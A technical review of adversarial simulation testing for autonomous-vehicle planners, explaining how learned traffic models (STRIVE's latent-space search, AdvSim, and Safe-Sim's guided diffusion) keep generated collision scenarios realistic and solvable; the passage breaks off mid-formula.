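# Learned traffic models as realism constraints in adversarial driving tests

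## Why the search for driving failures needs a model of normal traffic

Adversarial testing of self-driving cars is the search, usually in simulation, for traffic situations in which the car fails, most often by colliding. The car under test is called the *ego vehicle*. Most of these tests target its *planner*, the software that predicts what other road users will do and chooses the ego vehicle's path. An *adversary* is a simulated road user whose behaviour the tester alters to make the planner fail, such as a car that cuts in late or a van that brakes for no visible reason.

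Testers usually create such situations by altering recordings of real traffic, though they can also invent them from nothing. They take a few seconds of a recording, change how one or more of the other vehicles moved, and run the planner in the changed scene. The hard part is deciding which changes to allow. Many researchers now do this with a *learned traffic prior*, a model trained on recorded driving that assigns a probability to each possible motion in a given scene.

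### Rare events and absurd attacks

Recordings alone contain too few failures to test with. According to Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, collecting one fatal crash takes about 10⁸ miles of driving at the safety level of human drivers. They also show why collecting more ordinary miles helps so little. If only a fraction ρ of the samples carries information about safety, a training signal averaged over all samples has at least 1/ρ times the variance of one computed from the informative samples alone, under an independence assumption that they state. When ρ is one in a million, the variance is at least a million times higher, and noise overwhelms the useful signal.

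Simulation alone does not solve this problem. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* that estimating the probability p of a rare event with relative error ε takes roughly 1/(pε²) runs of plain random simulation. An event with probability 10⁻⁵ would take about ten million runs to estimate with a relative error of 10%.

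When researchers reward the surrounding traffic only for causing collisions, they get odd ones. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, show cars colliding head-on, tail to tail and broadside, and warn that such cases make safety reports misleading. Head-on and broadside crashes also happen on real roads, so these are presumably odd because the drivers steer into them for no reason.

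Even a search that penalizes improbable actions can still find a second kind of useless failure, in which the car has done nothing wrong and an engineer has nothing to fix. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, studied a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. Their search controlled the pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's sensors, and it penalized improbable actions. The most common failure it found was still of this kind. In one example, the pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it passed. In another set-up, the car had stopped well short of the crossing and the pedestrian came up to it.

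A scenario must therefore be *solvable*, meaning that some drivable ego path avoids the collision. Corso and colleagues used a related test based on fault. They counted a collision only if the car had broken Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal set of rules on safe distance and braking, for more than a set share of the time. In most of the failures found after this change, the car was behaving improperly for over a quarter of the simulated steps. However, this test can exclude solvable collisions, since a car may follow every rule and still crash where an earlier swerve would have prevented it.

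### Open loop and closed loop

How much an engineer can learn from a failure also depends on who can react to whom in the test. In an *open-loop* test, the planner's output has no effect on how the scene unfolds. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the ego vehicle follows its recorded path while the planner proposes trajectories, which are scored by how close they come to what the human driver did. *nuPlan* (Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues, 2021) argues that this kind of scoring penalizes good driving. Merging now and merging a little later may be equally sound, but the recording contains only one of them.

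In a *closed loop*, the ego vehicle follows its planner, and the planner and the other road users keep reacting to each other. In a halfway form, the ego vehicle still follows its planner, but the other road users replay the recording. This replay can itself cause collisions. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind can hit it because replayed cars don't react.

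The simulator of Karnchanachari and colleagues therefore offers reactive cars. These follow the centre of their lane and set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle in front. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their recorded movements. The reactive cars are predictable and never cut in, so they make poor adversaries. One reason to learn a traffic model from data is to get more varied behaviour.

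### Three kinds of learned traffic model

A *variational autoencoder* has two neural networks, an encoder that compresses a trajectory or the joint motion of a whole scene into a short list of numbers, and a decoder that rebuilds the motion from that list. The space of these lists is the *latent space*. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the lists close to a simple distribution, typically a normal one. Decoding a point drawn from this distribution generates new traffic. An attacker can therefore search over a handful of numbers instead of hundreds of coordinates, and can use the distribution's density at a point as a rough measure of how ordinary the decoded motion is.

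*Diffusion models* are trained by adding noise to real examples and having a network learn to remove it step by step, as Song, Ye and colleagues (2025) explain in *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, their survey of 91 studies. To generate a trajectory, the network starts with pure noise and removes it until a clean trajectory is left. Because this takes many steps, a tester can nudge the half-finished trajectory at each step towards an objective such as a collision, a technique called *guidance*. The exact probability of a finished trajectory is hard to compute, so plausibility depends mainly on the denoising steps, which keep drawing the motion back towards what the training data contained.

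*Next-token motion models* work like language models, which predict each fragment of text, or token, from the ones before it, but their tokens are small movements. They divide each road user's path into short time steps and replace the movement in each step with the nearest entry in a fixed vocabulary. A network then outputs a probability for every entry that could come next. It is usually a transformer, which weighs all parts of its input against one another. *MotionLM* (2023) forecasts the motion of several road users in this way. The probability of a whole trajectory is the product of its step probabilities, and a tester can also see which moves are common at any single step and exclude the rest.

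### The recordings behind the models

Three public datasets supply much of the training material. The smallest, nuScenes, contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, about 5.5 hours in total, from Boston and Singapore. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) report picking these scenes by hand from 15 hours of driving because they looked interesting. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset covers six US cities. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) give its size as 574 hours over 1,750 km of distinct roadway, also in 20-second pieces. They used database queries to find merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, hard accelerations and similar events in a far larger set of recordings.

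nuPlan, the largest of the three, was recorded in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Its makers announced 1,500 hours in 2021, but the released dataset holds 1,282. They told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, and left out night and heavy rain because these would have degraded the automatic labelling. Even at an average of 30 miles an hour, 1,282 hours comes to less than 40,000 miles, or about 1/2,600 of the distance Liu and Feng give per fatal crash.

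"Normal traffic" in these models therefore depends on how the training data was selected. The data under-represents crashes because they are rare, and it over-represents busy intersections if the collectors sought them out. A probability under such a model measures resemblance to the training data, not frequency on the road.

### The general objective

Write s for the scene (the map and everyone's past motion), x for the future motion of the other road users, and L(x) for an attack loss, which gets smaller as the ego vehicle, driven by its planner, gets closer to a collision. With p(x | s) for the probability under the learned traffic prior, the search is to

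minimise L(x) − λ log p(x | s)

over x, where the number λ sets the price of unlikely behaviour. The logarithm is convenient because it turns a product of step probabilities into a sum. It also grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so that absurd behaviour becomes very expensive.

Another form of the penalty, given in a Stanford AI Lab post on black-box safety validation, uses p itself. The post describes this as a practical substitute for a better cost, which would measure only the distance to failure until a failure occurs and only the probability after that. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the target as the most probable trajectory that ends in failure. This goal is stricter than falsification, which accepts any failure, and differs from estimating how often failures happen. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box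 Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Corso, Moss and colleagues, treats these as three separate tasks.

The prior in the formula above acts as a *soft penalty*, which means the search is penalised for choosing unlikely behaviour but can still choose it. Under a *hard restriction*, the search can never choose behaviour below a probability cut-off or outside a fixed set.

Suppose an adversary cuts in ahead of the ego vehicle with lateral acceleration a, and that this leaves a gap of 4 − 2a metres. Contact occurs once a reaches 2. Let the prior on a be a standard normal distribution, in suitable units, so that −log p(a) equals a²/2 plus a constant. With the gap as the attack loss, the search minimises

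4 − 2a + λa²/2.

Setting the derivative −2 + λa to zero gives a = 2/λ and a gap of 4 − 4/λ metres. With λ = 2 the search settles on a = 1, two metres short of contact, and the planner appears safe. It finds the collision only if λ ≤ 1. A λ that is too small brings its own trouble: at λ = 0.5 the answer is a = 4, a manoeuvre that the prior would produce about three times in 100,000, although a = 2 would already have caused the crash. The version that switches to probability after failure stops at a = 2. (With p in place of log p, the penalty in this example would be useless. The density of a standard normal never exceeds 0.4, so a large enough a always outweighs it.)

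If the penalty is replaced by a hard limit that restricts a to the central 95 per cent of the prior, |a| ≤ 1.96, the smallest gap the search can reach is 4 − 3.92 = 0.08 metres. The search then never finds the collision, however long it runs, even though a exceeds 2 in about one cut-in out of 44 under the same prior. If the limit is widened to the central 99 per cent, |a| ≤ 2.58, the collision is within reach again. A hard limit guarantees that no attack beyond the cut-off will appear in the results, which no soft penalty can do. However, a clean test result may then be due to the cut-off and have little to do with the planner.

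### Two early searches

O'Kelly and colleagues were already using learned driver models to search for dangerous drives in 2018. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to imitate drivers in NGSIM, a public set of highway videos, and put five such drivers around an ego vehicle on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Interstate 80 in California. They measured danger by time-to-collision, the time left before two vehicles would meet on their current course, with shorter times being more dangerous. They searched with the cross-entropy method, which simulates a batch of drives, picks out the most dangerous one per cent or so, shifts the sampling distribution towards them and repeats. They then reweighted the final samples by their probability under the original driver model to estimate how often danger arises in ordinary traffic.

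The search produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling by boxing the ego vehicle in and speeding up the cars behind it by 20 per cent. To keep the drivers reasonably human, O'Kelly and colleagues let the search move the average of each adjustable network weight by no more than 0.01. They measured danger by time-to-collision from the centre of the ego vehicle, which gives sideswipes lower values than front or rear impacts, so sideswipes became frequent among the worst cases.

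*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) instead uses many recorded scenes and no learned drivers. It changes the acceleration and path curvature of a nearby vehicle within set bounds, and a simple model of steering geometry turns these controls into a trajectory that a real vehicle could drive. It then updates the laser-scanner data to match, runs the whole driving system, and uses the resulting loss to choose the next change. The altered vehicle may not touch other vehicles or cross the ego vehicle's recorded path in a way that would cause a collision. This guarantees that the scenario is solvable, because the recorded path stays safe, but it also excludes every solvable attack that would require the ego vehicle to leave that path.

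The share of scenes ending in a collision within five seconds rose from 8.5 to 32.0 per cent for one planner and from 14.5 to 42.2 per cent for another. The test was open loop, meaning that each system planned once, from one second of laser data, and could not correct itself afterwards. Replanning might have prevented some of these collisions. For the first planner, the collision rate peaked at 33.5 per cent with two adversarial vehicles and fell to 26.9 per cent with five. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be because physically plausible combinations become harder to find.

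A car can obey the laws of motion and still do what no driver would, so physical plausibility is a weak test of realism. Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) made this criticism of AdvSim and similar methods in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. They built STRIVE, which alters recorded scenes in the latent space of a learned traffic model.

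## STRIVE: searching the latent space of a traffic model

STRIVE ("Stress-Test Drive") takes eight seconds of recorded traffic, keeps the first two unchanged and alters the other six until another vehicle collides with the ego vehicle. It does this by changing the latent vectors that its traffic model decodes into the motion of every vehicle in the scene, whereas AdvSim changed the controls of selected vehicles directly.

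Rempe and colleagues assume perfect perception, so the planner always receives the other vehicles' true positions. They treat the planner as a black box. The search can run the planner and record its path, but has no access to its internal workings, so it cannot calculate how a small change in the traffic would alter that path.

### The traffic model

The model is a *conditional* variational autoencoder, meaning its networks also receive the scene (the map and the first two seconds of motion). It builds on *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021), which used latent variables to generate the motion of all road users in a scene jointly.

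Each vehicle is a node in a graph, linked to every other vehicle. The node holds the vehicle's past motion, size, type (car or truck) and a piece of the map extending 60 metres ahead. In a step called message passing, the network computes a feature for each pair of vehicles, pools the features that concern a given vehicle and updates that vehicle's node. The model's prediction for one vehicle can therefore depend on the vehicles around it.

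A *prior network* reads the nodes and outputs a normal distribution over latent vectors for each vehicle i:

p(zᵢ | X, M) = N(μᵢ, σᵢ)

Here X is the past motion of all vehicles, M is the map, and zᵢ is a vector of 32 numbers. This distribution is STRIVE's learned traffic prior.

The decoder turns the latent vectors into six seconds of motion, in twelve half-second steps. At each step it passes messages between the vehicles once and outputs a forward acceleration and an angular acceleration for each vehicle. The *kinematic bicycle model*, which simplifies steering geometry by treating a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, converts these into the next position, heading and speed. The decoder then updates every node, including its piece of the map, before the next step.

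Searching over latent vectors helps because every change passes through the trained decoder, which coordinates a vehicle's twelve steps with one another and also adjusts the neighbouring vehicles. It doesn't reduce the number of variables, since each vehicle's latent vector has 32 numbers and the controls it replaces have 24 (two accelerations at each of twelve steps).

The training loss has four terms. The first is the squared distance between the decoded and recorded paths. The second keeps the encoder's latent vectors for real futures close to the distribution that the prior network predicts from the past alone. The third, from TrafficSim, covers each vehicle with discs and penalises overlap between the discs of different vehicles. The fourth penalises leaving the drivable area. Rempe and colleagues applied it only to the car that made the recording, because many other vehicles in nuScenes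 appear outside the annotated map.

On the nuScenes forecasting test, the best of ten futures sampled from STRIVE's traffic model lay on average 1.75 metres from the true path, compared with 1.45 metres for AgentFormer, a leading forecasting model of the time. Removing the bicycle model reduced STRIVE's error to 1.60 metres, but Rempe and colleagues kept it because an attack can push latent vectors far from anything seen in training, and the vehicles must still move realistically. Even without an attack, 10.6 per cent of the model's predicted trajectories for cars and trucks left the drivable area.

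### A stand-in for the planner

An efficient search needs gradients, which show how a small change in each latent vector would change the loss, but a black-box planner provides none. STRIVE therefore gives the ego vehicle its own latent vector, z_plan, and decodes it along with the others. The decoded ego path, Ŷ, serves as a differentiable copy of the path Y that the real planner drives.

Each round of the search begins by decoding all the latent vectors. The real planner then drives through the resulting traffic. One update brings the copy closer to the real path by minimising

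‖Ŷ − Y‖² − α log p(z_plan | X, M)

with α set to only 0.00001, so that matching the planner takes clear precedence over ordinary driving. A second update moves the other vehicles' latent vectors so as to bring about a collision with the copy. The search runs for 200 rounds, which takes six to seven minutes for a scene with ten vehicles.

By the end, the copy of the rule-based planner used in the main experiments was on average 1.23 metres from the planner's real path. The ego vehicle is about 4.1 metres long, so the copy was accurate enough to use as a target, though an error of that size can turn a glancing collision into a miss.

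Rempe and colleagues call these tests closed loop because the planner replans five times a second as the traffic unfolds. Within each run, however, the other vehicles follow paths the decoder has already produced. They adjust to the ego vehicle only between rounds, through the copy. The finished scenario is therefore only partly closed loop, since the other vehicles no longer react.

### Choosing the attacker

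AdvSim picks its adversaries before the search begins. STRIVE lets all the vehicles compete for the role. Its adversarial loss is

L_adv = Σᵢ Σₜ δᵢₜ ‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖²

where yᵢₜ is the position of vehicle i at time t and ŷₜ is the position of the ego vehicle's copy. The weights are

δᵢₜ = exp(−‖yᵢₜ − ŷₜ‖) / Σⱼ Σₛ exp(−‖yⱼₛ − ŷₛ‖)

where j and s run over all vehicles and all time steps. This is a *softmin*, a smooth way of picking out the smallest value. The weights add up to one, and most of the total goes to the vehicle and moment with the shortest distance.

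With only two cars at a single time step, one 5 metres from the ego vehicle and the other 8 metres away, the nearer car's weight is e³, or about 20, times the other's, so the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. Nearly all the pull towards a collision acts on the nearer car. The other car still receives a little of it, and would receive the larger share if it became the nearer one.

Without these weights, all the vehicles converge on the ego vehicle. When Rempe and colleagues removed them, along with two other parts of the loss, the share of scenes ending in a collision rose to 45.9 per cent, but only 58.1 per cent of those collisions were solvable.

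STRIVE also sets δ to zero for any vehicle behind the ego vehicle, since a planner can do little about a car that deliberately hits it from behind. Rear collisions still occurred in several scenarios, when a car in front braked suddenly, the ego vehicle braked too, and a third vehicle hit it from behind. Rempe and colleagues added a separate penalty against such accidental hits, although their project page also presents these chain reactions as an interesting ability of the method. A search that controlled only one adversary would have been less likely to find them.

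### Relaxing the prior for the attacker

The second part of the objective keeps the latent vectors likely:

L_prior = −(1/N) Σᵢ γᵢ log p(zᵢ | X, M), with γᵢ = 1 − Σₜ δᵢₜ

N is the number of vehicles other than the ego vehicle. This is a soft penalty, but its weight varies by vehicle, whereas the general objective uses a single number, λ. A vehicle that is far away has almost no δ, so its γ is close to one and it receives essentially the full penalty for unlikely behaviour. For the most likely attacker, γ falls towards zero.

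In the example above, the nearer car has a γ of 0.05 and the farther one 0.95. The implementation converts γ into a penalty coefficient between 0.005 and 1, so the nearer car receives about 5 per cent of the full penalty, and a car with all the δ weight would receive 0.5 per cent. Because the δ weights sum to one, the reductions do too, so the search can exempt one vehicle almost completely or halve the penalty for each of two equally close vehicles.

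Rempe and colleagues introduced γ because they found it hard to produce collisions under a large prior loss. The training data contains no collisions, so the model assigns a very low probability to the last moments before one. As a result, the learned prior constrains the attacking vehicle least, even though that vehicle's realism matters most. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the prior as constraining STRIVE's search to realistic behaviour, which is more accurate for the bystanders than for the attacker.

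Several constraints still limit the attacker. A separate term pulls each latent vector towards the one that reproduces the recording, and for the attacker this term keeps at least a tenth of its full strength. The penalties for hitting bystanders and leaving the drivable area stay at full strength. The decoder also tends to produce motion like the real driving it learned from, though it was not trained on latent vectors far outside the usual range.

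The bicycle model sits below the decoder. *KING* (2022), another method for generating dangerous scenarios, uses the same model as a strong prior on physically plausible motion. The model rules out a car that slides sideways or turns on the spot, but not, by itself, a turn too sharp for the car's speed. In *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning*, Polack, Altché and colleagues (2019) had to limit the steering angle according to speed to keep the model valid.

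An experiment in the appendix to the STRIVE paper tests the effect of γ. Rempe and colleagues ran two versions without the pull towards the recording, one with γ and one in which the prior penalised the attacker as heavily as the other vehicles. Collisions occurred in 34.6 per cent of scenes with γ and 30.5 per cent without it. The negative log-likelihood of the attacker's latent vector, which is lower for more ordinary behaviour, was 611.6 with γ and 110.4 without. Applying the full prior to the attacker thus reduced the collision rate by about four percentage points and made the attacker's behaviour far more ordinary by the model's own measure. The share of collisions that were solvable was slightly lower without γ, at 76.1 per cent against 80.1.

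The case for γ is therefore weaker than the paper's main text suggests, at least with these settings. Rempe and colleagues chose the settings by looking at a small set of generated scenarios. They do say that dropping γ suits users who want collisions to arise in more typical traffic.

Another version kept γ but removed the prior loss. This hardly changed the collision rate, which went from 27.4 to 27.2 per cent, or the attacker's negative log-likelihood, which went from 555.9 to 571.8. The attackers left the drivable area more often, in 19.1 per cent of collisions instead of 13.3, and the bystanders became less likely under the prior. So in the full version of STRIVE, the prior loss mainly affects the surrounding traffic. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran STRIVE on their own autoencoder and likewise suspected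 that STRIVE's prior regularises too weakly.

### How often the planners crashed

The experiments began with 1,200 eight-second sequences from nuScenes, some overlapping. A filter removed scenes that offered little chance of a useful collision. It sampled 20 futures for each scene from the traffic model and kept the scene if, in at least one future, another vehicle came within 10 metres of the ego vehicle, was not behind it and was not separated from it by undrivable ground. The ego vehicle also had to move faster than one metre per second at some point, because a stationary car cannot avoid a collision. Fewer than 500 scenes passed.

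Rempe and colleagues attacked two planners. *Replay* repeats the human driver's path and cannot react to anything. The *rule-based* planner reads possible routes from a map of lanes, predicts how other vehicles will move along those routes and estimates the probability of a collision for each path it could take. It then picks the path that covers the most distance among those below a set risk limit.

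The rule-based planner crashed in 1.2 per cent of the unaltered scenes. It crashed in 27.4 per cent after the attack, and 86.8 per cent of these later collisions were solvable. The 496 scenes left after filtering therefore yielded about 136 collisions, about 118 of them solvable, or roughly one usable scenario for every ten initial sequences. Replay crashed in 43.7 per cent of its scenes, and 82.4 per cent of those collisions were solvable.

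The collision rate depends on the choice of scenes as well as the attack. *Safety-Critical Closed-Loop Traffic Simulation with Controllable Adversaries* (Chang et al., 2024) reports a rate of 36.4 per cent from running the released code against the same rule-based planner. Crowding seems to matter less, since the search mostly alters vehicles within 10 metres of the ego vehicle and barely changes distant ones. In scenes with at least 20 vehicles, the rate was 21.2 per cent.

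### The comparison with the Bicycle baseline

To test what the learned model contributes, Rempe and colleagues built *Bicycle*, a version without it that resembles AdvSim. Bicycle searches directly over one vehicle's accelerations and passes them through the bicycle model, with penalties for strong acceleration, collisions with bystanders and driving off the road. It drops AdvSim's requirement that the adversary stay clear of the ego vehicle's recorded path, a rule that would have excluded every collision when Replay was the planner.

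The comparison used only the Replay planner. Bicycle has no differentiable copy of the planner, so with a reactive planner it must estimate gradients by running the planner repeatedly with slightly different traffic. This took about 40 times as long, or several hours per scenario. The figures below cover the 139 scenes in which both methods caused a collision.

| Measure | Bicycle | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
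| Adversary's acceleration (m/s²) | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| Adversary's off-road rate (%) | 16.5 | 10.8 |
| Distance to the most similar recorded path (m) | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Adversary's negative log-likelihood | 962.9 | 323.4 |
| Solvable collisions (%) | 73.4 | 83.5 |

The likelihood row looks the most dramatic but is the weakest evidence, because it is computed with STRIVE's own prior. Rempe and colleagues had to fit Bicycle's trajectories into STRIVE's latent space before scoring them, and the same prior had already guided STRIVE's search, though only lightly. The count of solvable collisions also depends on STRIVE's model, because they used it to search for a way to avoid each collision.

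Acceleration is a fairer measure. Bicycle's adversaries accelerated twice as hard as STRIVE's, even though only Bicycle's loss penalised acceleration directly. Both methods use the bicycle model, so it cannot explain the difference. STRIVE's off-road rate of 10.8 per cent was close to the 10.6 per cent that its traffic model produced in ordinary forecasting.

Part of STRIVE's advantage may come from its ability to choose the attacker. Bicycle had to use the vehicle the filter selected, even when another was better placed. In one example on the project page, STRIVE produces a more plausible collision by using a different car. In another, where both methods appear to have had the same opportunity, Bicycle's adversary loops around to hit the ego vehicle, while STRIVE's slows down and causes a rear-end collision. A baseline that could also choose its attacker would have separated the effect of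 that choice from the rest of STRIVE's advantage.

### The search for a way out

AdvSim ensures that its scenarios are solvable by keeping the recorded ego path clear, whereas STRIVE allows any collision and then searches for an ego path that avoids it.

This *solution search* holds the other vehicles to the paths they took in the attack and adjusts z_plan so that the ego vehicle avoids them, stays on the drivable area and drives in a way that is likely under the prior. The other latent vectors need small corrections, because the decoder would otherwise change the other vehicles' paths in response to the new ego path. The search looks eight seconds ahead instead of six, to exclude paths on which the ego vehicle reaches the end of the scenario unharmed but can no longer avoid a crash. If the search finds no safe path, Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario.

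The solution search makes errors in both directions. It optimises the whole path at once, so the path can account for events that a driver could not yet foresee. For one collision in a roundabout, the "solution" was not to enter the roundabout. Some collisions counted as solvable may therefore have been avoidable only in hindsight.

The solution search also rejects some scenarios that do have a solution. Rempe and colleagues ran the rule-based planner with many different settings on the scenarios the search had kept and those it had rejected. On average, 29.8 per cent of the settings avoided the collision in scenarios where the search had found a solution, compared with 11.8 per cent where it had found none. The gap shows that the search picks up differences in difficulty. But a collision that an ordinary planner can avoid with the right settings is solvable, so some of the discarded scenarios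 should have stayed in.

### What the collisions revealed about the planner

Rempe and colleagues sorted the collisions by the direction from which the adversary hit the ego vehicle and the way the adversary was facing at impact. They used k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points around a set number of centres, to divide over 400 collisions into ten clusters, then named the clusters by looking at examples. The names include head-on, T-bone, merge, cut-off and behind, most with a left and a right version.

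Head-on collisions were the most common. Collisions from behind were the most likely to have no solution. Replay was much more prone to collisions from being cut off than the rule-based planner, which could brake in time.

The researchers then tried to improve the rule-based planner by testing 432 combinations of settings, such as its top speed, its maximum acceleration and the collision risk it accepts. They chose the best combination for ordinary scenes, then attacked the planner to generate hard scenes. The table gives results on scenes not used for tuning. The hard test scenes are limited to those in which at least one combination let the planner avoid a collision.

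| Version of the planner | Collisions in ordinary scenes (%) | Collisions in hard scenes (%) | Collision speed in hard scenes (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on ordinary scenes | 4.6 | 68.6 | 10.48 |
| Tuned on ordinary and hard scenes together | 6.0 | 51.4 | 13.88 |
| Separate settings for dangerous situations | 4.6 | 54.3 | 10.86 |

Tuning on both kinds of scene together prevented many of the hard collisions. It also made the planner drive more aggressively, so it crashed more often in ordinary traffic. The hard collisions that remained happened at higher speeds, as can occur when a planner speeds up to avoid a collision.

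The third version keeps the ordinary settings and adds a second set for dangerous situations. A neural network trained on STRIVE's scenarios selects between them based on the last two seconds of traffic. This gave most of the benefit in hard scenes without worsening performance in ordinary ones. A comparison version that switched automatically two seconds before the expected collision had the same collision rates, so the network's timing was not limiting the planner's performance.

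The three rates for hard scenes match 24, 18 and 19 collisions out of 35. If the test set was that small, the second and third versions would differ by only one scene, and the fall from 68.6 per cent would be a difference of only five or six.

For many of the hard scenes used in tuning, no combination of settings helped. These were mostly head-on collisions, collisions with a vehicle at the front right and collisions from behind. Rempe and colleagues attribute this to the planner strictly following the lanes on its map, since the nuScenes lane map has no links for changing lanes. When a car comes towards it in its lane, the planner can brake or speed up, but it cannot swerve. Fixing this requires letting the planner leave its lane, which tuning cannot do.

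They had built this planner themselves and already knew about the limitation. The experiment therefore shows that the clusters can help identify a known fault, which is a reasonable first test. The paper does not establish whether the clusters would be as easy to interpret for a planner whose faults are unknown, which is a harder question.

### Limits

STRIVE has trouble producing behaviour that is realistic but rare in its training data. Rempe and colleagues give the example of a parked car pulling out, a common hazard in city driving. They may have made this worse by removing data from moments when a vehicle overlapped substantially with a car park or undrivable ground. STRIVE can also produce unrealistic behaviour. When no other vehicle is in a good position to attack, the adversary sometimes drives across undrivable ground to reach the ego vehicle. Rempe and colleagues consider such cases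 easy to detect and discard.

The main experiments include only cars and trucks. In a trial, Rempe and colleagues trained the traffic model on all types of road user and generated collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but only against Replay and with the adversary chosen in advance. The method does not cover errors in detecting or tracking other vehicles, or faults that don't result in a collision between vehicles.

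STRIVE also cannot add or remove objects or alter the map. It only changes how the existing traffic moves. NVIDIA's *Generating AI-Based Potential Accident Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles*, which describes the use of STRIVE in the company's DRIVE Sim simulator, gives an example in which the method turns one recorded drive into several accidents with different vehicles, all at the same intersection. Some of the 1,200 starting sequences came from scenes that Rempe and colleagues had used to train the traffic model, so many of the attacks took place on roads in the model's training data.

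## Safe-Sim: steering a diffusion model towards a collision

STRIVE fixes the other vehicles' paths before each run, so its attacker cannot respond if the planner brakes. *Safe-Sim*, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, lets both sides respond. Every half second, the planner chooses a new path for the ego vehicle and a diffusion model generates new paths for all the others, covering the next 3.2 seconds. Guidance steers one of these paths towards the ego vehicle while the model is still generating it.

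### From noise to a drivable path

Safe-Sim's model follows the design of Controllable Traffic Generation (CTG), which Zhong, Rempe and colleagues (2022) presented in *Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation*. They built CTG to make simulated vehicles obey rules that a user can change after training, such as a speed limit or a destination.

The model works on actions, meaning an acceleration and a turning rate for each time step. Let u₀ be the actions of a recorded vehicle. Training adds normally distributed noise ε to them, and after k of 100 steps the sequence is

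uₖ = √ᾱₖ u₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) ε.

The number ᾱₖ falls from one towards zero as k grows, so the recorded actions fade and the share of noise increases. A network learns to predict u₀ from the noisy actions, the local map and the recent motion of nearby vehicles. To generate a new path, CTG starts from a noisy sequence and denoises it in steps. At each step, the network predicts the finished actions, and CTG moves the sequence part of the way towards that prediction and adds a little fresh noise.

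A *unicycle model* converts the actions into positions. The acceleration changes the vehicle's speed, the turning rate changes its heading, and the vehicle moves in the direction it faces, so it cannot slide sideways. Unlike STRIVE's bicycle model, the unicycle model does not require a vehicle to move in order to turn, so by itself it would let a parked car spin on the spot.

When Zhong and colleagues stopped enforcing this simple unicycle model, the share of vehicles that crashed or left the road rose from 16 to over 60 per cent, and the realism distance rose from 0.36 to more than 3. The realism distance compares acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) in simulated and recorded traffic, with lower values meaning a closer match.

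### Guidance as sampling

CTG gives each path x a score r(x), which is higher the better the path satisfies the chosen rule. Zhong and colleagues write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions such as "the speed always stays below the limit". At each denoising step, they shift the network's prediction in the direction that raises r. They also limit the size of the shift, and this limit shrinks as the noise decreases.

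In theory, this process draws paths with a probability proportional to

p(x | s) · exp(r(x)).

For an attack, one can set r = −L/λ, where L is the attack loss. The logarithm of the expression is then −1/λ times the general objective, L − λ log p(x | s). Guidance therefore makes the same trade-off between danger and likelihood as a soft penalty, but it draws samples around the optimum instead of returning the optimum itself.

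The difference shows in the earlier cut-in example, where a collision occurs once the lateral acceleration a reaches 2. With λ = 2, the search returned a = 1 and missed the collision. Guided sampling with the same λ draws a from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16 per cent of the samples collide.

CTG also generates several guided paths and keeps the one with the best score, a step called filtration. In the cut-in example, the most dangerous of 20 guided samples is a collision about 97 per cent of the time. Without guidance, it would still be a collision about 37 per cent of the time. Filtration is therefore a second attack, alongside guidance, and λ does not account for it.

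In practice, guidance only approximates this distribution because it has to judge an unfinished path. Safe-Sim judges the network's prediction of the finished path, x̂₀, and shifts it by

x̃₀ = x̂₀ − α Σₖ ∇J(x̂₀).

Here J is a cost, Σₖ is the noise variance at step k and α sets the guidance strength. The gradient is taken with respect to the noisy path, so it passes back through the network. Chang and colleagues report that computing J on the clean prediction gives smoother and more stable paths. Each shift subtracts the gradient to lower J, whereas CTG adds a gradient to raise its score.

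### What the cost contains

Safe-Sim's cost has five terms:

J = ρ (J_coll + J_v + J_ttc) + J_route + J_Gauss.

The weight ρ determines which vehicle attacks. In one version, a softmin like STRIVE's gives most of the weight to the vehicle nearest the ego vehicle at each moment. In the other, the tester picks a vehicle in or near the ego vehicle's lane to be the attacker throughout.

The collision term needs a correction. The paper prints it as minus the sum of d(t), the distance between attacker and ego vehicle at each time step. Since the update lowers J, this version would drive the attacker away. The *Supplementary Material* by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues describes the aim as causing a collision by minimising the distance. The term that matches this aim and the update is

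J_coll = Σₜ d(t).

The other four terms all work with the minus sign in the update, so the error is in the collision term. Its sign may have been carried over from *DiffScene*, an earlier diffusion attack by Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, though this is a guess. *DiffScene* also uses minus a distance, but it maximises its objective, so the sign is correct there.

Even with the correct sign, the term rewards staying close more than colliding. An attacker that stays 5 metres away for all 32 time steps has distances that sum to 160 metres. One that closes steadily from 12 metres to contact has a sum of about 186 metres, so it scores worse.

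The time-to-collision term, J_ttc, helps to correct this. It assumes that both vehicles keep their current velocity and calculates how soon they will be closest, t, and how far apart they will then be, d. Each time step contributes

−exp(−t²/2λₜ − d²/2λ_d),

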